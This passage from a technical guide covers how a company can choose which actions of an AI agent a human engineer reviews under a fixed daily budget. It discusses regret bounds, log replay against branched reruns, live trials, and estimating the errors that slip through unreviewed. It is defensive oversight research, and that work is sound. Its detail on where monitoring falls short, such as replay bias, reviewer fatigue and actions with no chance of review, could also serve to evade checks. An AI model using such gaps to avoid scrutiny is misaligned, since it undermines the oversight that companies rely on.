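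Learning values is harder because the company's own reviews change the list it learns from. If the engineer corrects several addresses and the agent starts handling addresses more carefully, the error rate in the early reviews will be higher than the current one. A proof for one term of the regret bound may also rely on conditions that another term breaks, so the bound can't simply combine terms from separate papers.

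None of these papers gives a sublinear regret bound for trajectory coupling in a single long run with irreversible mistakes, a hard review budget and feedback only from reviewed actions. The two-world example shows that such a bound would need at least one more assumption, such as that the company knows enough about the agent in advance or has a mentor who answers whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar.

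The amount that reviewer error adds to the regret bound depends on the oracle's reviewer. If the policy and the oracle use the same engineer with a fixed catch rate, it adds nothing, because missed errors already lower the value of each review. If the oracle has a perfect reviewer, it can add as much as the harm that the engineer would miss in the oracle's reviews. With $125,000 of expected harm in the 20 chosen actions and a catch rate of 80%, that is $25,000, and it grows with the number of reviews.

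The catch rate may also fall as the engineer does more reviews. Each review then lowers the value of later ones even if the agent's actions stay the same, so L has to include this effect. If one review lowers the catch rate by one percentage point for the rest of the day, and the remaining actions carry $200,000 of expected harm, that review changes the later review values by $2,000 in total. With 20 reviews, 2BL is then $80,000, so even mild fatigue can make the bound too loose to use.

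## Test a review policy on real runs

The regret bounds are too loose to show which policy suits a particular agent, so a company has to compare policies on its own runs. It can do this in five steps:

1. Log complete runs. For each action, save the command, its score, the reviews left, the decision, the chance that the action had of getting a review, and what the engineer found.
2. Give every policy the same budget. Di and colleagues ran all their policies through one program that blocked any check over the cap, so no policy could gain by overspending.
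3. Include simple baselines, such as reviewing 20 actions at random, reviewing every 20th action, and reviewing the actions with the highest scores.
4. Compute an oracle to see how much room there is for improvement.
5. Run the best policy live against the current one.

Unreviewed actions give no feedback, so steps 3 and 4 require a few past days for which someone has gone back and checked all 400 actions.

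### When replaying a log works

The company replays a log by running a new policy through a past day's actions and adding up the value of the reviews the policy would have chosen. This total is correct under budget coupling alone, because the agent would have proposed the same 400 actions whatever the engineer reviewed.

Under trajectory coupling, the log is unreliable after the first decision where the new policy differs from the logged one. In the earlier example, stopping the invoice deletion made the agent drop its plan to delete two more tables. If the log comes from a day when the invoice deletion ran, a replay still includes the other two deletions. It may then count them as harm the new policy prevented by reviewing them, even though the agent would not have attempted them once the first was stopped.

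*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this problem for agents switched from one language model to another partway through a software-repair task, which is a bigger change than one review. The study used about 900 runs. After an early switch, the agent's next action differed from the log in about three-quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps were still valid. Replay also failed to predict any of the three successes that followed a switch, and it predicted two that did not happen. These are only five cases, because the models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks without a switch.

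Reweighting the log to resemble the new policy's runs doesn't solve the problem. If each logged action had a 5% chance of review, the probability that one day's reviews exactly match another policy's 20 choices would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, so almost no logged day would be usable. Gonuguntla notes that such corrections already break down over 50 steps.

### Branching from a saved state

Branching avoids these problems by running the agent again. On a test copy of the billing system, the software restores the state from just before an action, then lets the agent finish the run once with a review of that action and once without. The difference in harm between the two runs is the effect of the review, including its effect on later actions.

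The agent may also do better on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the review. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took failed runs from a simulated shop's back office and restarted them at random steps with the agent's original action, and the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. A useless review would have seemed to rescue more than a quarter of the failures. To correct for this, they subtract the success rate of a control branch that restarts at the same step with the original action.

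The saved state may also be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored identical copies of 24 saved states in which simulated tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the random-number sequence that decided when a tool failed, and restoring it removed every difference. A company should therefore compare an unchanged restored run with the original before it trusts any branch.

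Luck can also exaggerate regret. If reviewing and passing each have a 50% chance of success, an oracle that picks the better of two single runs succeeds 75% of the time. Every policy then appears to have a regret of 25 percentage points, although neither choice is better. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out that this inflation is the same for all policies tested on the same branches, so comparisons between them remain fair. In their tests, running both branches took about twice the computation of running one. To save computation, a company can branch from a sample of actions instead of all 400.

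### How a policy can score well by reviewing less

*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) compared policies for checking language models' answers to 500 programming problems and 5,000 mathematics problems. All the policies had the same cap on the total cost of checks. "Heteroskedastic" means the uncertainty score is more reliable for some groups of answers than for others.

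The fixed threshold selects answers with high uncertainty relative to their expected cost. The global learner adjusts one scoring rule and one price for all answers as results come in. The grouped rule sorts answers into four groups by expected cost and gives each group its own threshold, but doesn't learn from results. The table shows the share of checks that found an error when the budget was 20% of the cost of checking everything.

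| Problems and model | Random | Fixed threshold | Global learner | Threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 66.1% |
| Programming, LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24.6% | 38.4% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 60.8% | 77.4% | 68.1% | 75.8% |

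On programming, the global learner barely beat the fixed threshold and lost clearly to the grouped rule. With a 10% budget, the grouped rule's lead over the fixed threshold reached 17 points for LLaMA3. According to Yang, the same score was informative in some cost groups and nearly useless in others, so a better way of learning one shared rule could not help much.

Groups don't always help. On mathematics, the single fixed threshold did best, and on programming, splitting the answers into random groups did slightly worse than not splitting them. Yang therefore tested a version that compares the two rules on half of the data and uses groups only if they help. This version came within two points of the better rule in all five cases.

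The hit rate, or the share of reviews that find an error, can be misleading because it can rise when fewer actions are reviewed. A policy that leads to 5 reviews and 4 errors found has a hit rate of 80%. Another that leads to 20 reviews and 10 errors found has a hit rate of only 50%, but it stops 6 more errors.

Yang's results include a mild case of this. Assuming the four groups were the same size, the fixed threshold checked about 21.5 of every 100 Qwen3 programming answers and found 12.8 errors, while the grouped rule checked 20.2 and found 12.9. The grouped rule's hit rate was four points higher, mostly because it made fewer checks. In the group with the most expensive checks, its hit rate was lower (83.3% against 94.7%), but it checked more answers and found more errors. A company should therefore compare the total harm avoided and report how many reviews each policy used.

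### Poor ranking or poor timing

A policy can fall short of the hindsight optimum because it reviews the wrong actions or because it uses its reviews at the wrong time. Di and colleagues separated these causes for a policy that scores each review by its immediate benefit. They added an oracle that knows exactly how much each review would help now but nothing about later ones. The gap between the hindsight optimum and this oracle measures poor timing, and the gap between this oracle and the policy measures poor ranking.

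The table gives average F1 scores over 30 simulated weeks. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent misses an event or responds to one that hasn't happened.

| Checks allowed per week | Total gap | From poor timing | From poor ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0457 | 0.0063 | 0.0394 |
| 21 | 0.0794 | 0.0028 | 0.0766 |
| 42 | 0.0741 | 0 | 0.0741 |
| 84 | 0.0342 | 0 | 0.0342 |

Timing accounted for 14% of the gap with 10 checks, 4% with 21, and none with 42 or more. Planning may help more than this when scores are imperfect. In another 30 weeks with 10 checks each, perfect timing added 0.0074 for an oracle with perfect scores, while a policy trained on whole-week schedules scored 0.0137 higher than one trained on immediate benefit.

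The billing company can measure how much of its gap from the hindsight optimum comes from poor ranking and how much from poor timing. To do this, it runs its policy twice on a fully checked day, once with the scores and once with the true review values. Suppose the policy avoids $82,000 of harm with the scores and $96,000 with the true values, while the hindsight optimum avoids $100,000. Poor ranking then accounts for $14,000 of the gap and poor timing for $4,000. Better scores may not recover all of the $14,000, because some errors have no visible signs before review.

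### Moving one check to the right place

A company can also test how it chooses what to check by keeping the number of checks fixed and moving one of them to a different item. In Nakayashiki (2026), *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, language models acted as business agents with six short memories and could look up the source records of two. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and must not be repeated, but a newer record had withdrawn that ban. The agents then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was the right choice under the current record.

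When the agents chose both checks themselves, only 34 of 150 decisions followed the current record. They decided correctly in all 32 cases where they looked up the critical record, compared with 2 of the other 118. When the experimenter redirected one of the two checks to the critical record, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record, so the agents could use the evidence once they had it.

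The gain depended on which record the check was redirected to. In a later replication, redirecting a check to the critical record raised the share of correct decisions by 81 percentage points, whereas redirecting it to another record raised the share by only 7, which could be due to chance. Ten other models also improved, from 92 to 247 correct decisions out of 250.

These gains show what better selection could achieve, but a usable policy might not match them, because the experimenter knew which record mattered. Still, a simple instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options worked just as well in a version with three such memories, raising correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. The outdated limit was easier to pick out in that version because it ruled out the most tempting option. Agents also chose the critical record more often with a larger budget, 17% of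 the time with two checks and 89% with four.

The billing company could plant an error in the account table on a test copy, run its policy, and then run it again with one of the 20 reviews moved to that table. If harm falls sharply, the policy is choosing the wrong actions. If it doesn't, the engineer is missing the error or the agent isn't using the correction.

### The live trial

In a live trial, the company should randomly assign whole days to each policy. If both policies ran on the same day, a review under one could change the agent's actions under the other.

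Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on branched runs of simulated household tasks, then tested them on 300 new tasks without further training. Each controller could hand a task over to a stronger model. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks and had a 37% success rate. A controller trained on the results of each choice handed over 35% and had a 45% success rate. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

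A review policy that does well on past failures may not do well on live runs. Canale and Soulis asked models to fix 62 failing runs by replacing one action in each. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it saw the whole run and knew that it had failed, but by only 31 points when it had to step in during the run. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

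A live trial can take a long time. Suppose four harmful actions a day get through under the old policy and three under the new one, and the daily counts vary as they would if the errors were independent. The company would need about 55 days of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it could count every harmful action.

### Estimate what the policy misses

If the software picks exploration reviews at random, they can also show how many errors get through. Suppose the policy chooses 15 of the 20 daily reviews, and the software picks the other five from the remaining 385 actions. After 12 days, the engineer has made 60 random checks and found no errors.

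If the true error rate among these actions is p, the chance of finding no errors in 60 checks is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This is below 5% when p is above 4.9%, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

An error rate of 5% would still mean about 19 wrong actions a day among the 380 that nobody reviews. Lowering the bound to 1% would require 299 checks without an error, which would take the engineer 60 days. If the engineer catches only 80% of errors, the bound after 60 checks is 6.1% instead of 4.9%. A single error among the 60 checks would raise the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

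The five random checks have to be spread over the whole day, since early actions may be safer than later ones. The software can do this by selecting each passed action with a chance of 5 in 385. The number of random checks then varies, so on some days one or two of the policy's 15 reviews have to be used for random checks instead.

### When some actions are likelier to get a review

The company may want to check payments more often than test runs. A simple average would then give payments too much weight. The solution is to count each error as 1/π errors, where π is the chance that the action had of getting a review:

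estimated errors = Σ y_i/π_i,

where the sum covers the reviewed actions, and y_i is 1 if action i was wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the 12 days include 480 payments and 4,140 other actions that the policy would let pass. Each payment has a 1 in 16 chance of review, and each of the other actions has a 1 in 138 chance.

| | Actions | Random checks | Errors found | Weight per error | Estimated errors |
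|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 480 | 30 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Other actions | 4,140 | 30 | 1 | 138 | 138 |
| Total | 4,620 | 60 | 4 | | 186 |

The estimated error rate is 186/4,620, or 4.0%. Dividing the 4 errors by the 60 checks gives 6.7%, which is too high because the sample contains so many payments. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses the same weights for a system that checks every flagged answer but only a random share of the rest. A flagged answer has a π of 1, so an error in it counts once.

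The estimate of 186 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 140, because a single error contributes 138 of it. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated estimates of this kind and found that standard confidence intervals can be unreliable in small samples, while safer intervals are often too wide to be useful.

Predictions can make the estimate more precise. The company adds up the predicted error probabilities for all the actions, then uses the random checks to estimate how far off that total is:

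estimated errors = Σ m_i + Σ (y_i − m_i)/π_i.

Here m_i is the predicted probability that action i is wrong. The first sum covers all actions and the second only the reviewed ones. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), this kind of method is right on average even if the predictions are wrong, as long as the company sets the review chances in advance and doesn't use an action's own review to predict its result.

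Neither formula works if some actions have no chance of review. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) makes this point about policies of always reading the largest or most uncertain items, which give no unbiased estimate of the unread items. It also gives the most precise way to estimate total harm from a fixed number of checks, which is to make each action's chance of review proportional to H√(p(1 − p)), where H is the harm and p the probability of error. This formula gives too few checks to actions that the model wrongly rates as safe, so every action should also have a minimum chance of review.

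### Common problems and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews run out before the risky actions arrive | The price starts too low or adjusts too slowly | Raise the starting price or the step size, and keep a reserve |
| Reviews are left over at the end of the day | The price is still high after an earlier burst | Use the b/s rule for the last part of the day |
| The hit rate is high, but many errors get through | The policy reviews too few actions | Lower the threshold, and compare total harm avoided |
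| A learning policy does no better than a fixed threshold | The same score means different things for different kinds of action | Try a threshold per group, and keep it only if it wins on past days |
| The policy still falls far short of the oracle when given the true review values | Poor timing | Plan reviews for the whole day |
| True review values close most of the gap to the oracle | Poor ranking | Improve the scores before changing the schedule |
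| Random checks find errors of a kind that the policy never reviews | The policy's estimate for that kind is stuck too low | Review that kind until the estimate recovers |
| A policy does well in replay but badly live | Reviews change the agent's later actions | Branch from saved states |
| Restored runs differ from the original with no change made | The saved state is incomplete, or the agent's choices are random | Save the missing state, run each branch several times, and include a control |
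| The engineer catches fewer planted errors late in the day | Fatigue or a growing queue | Cut the number of reviews or add a second reviewer |
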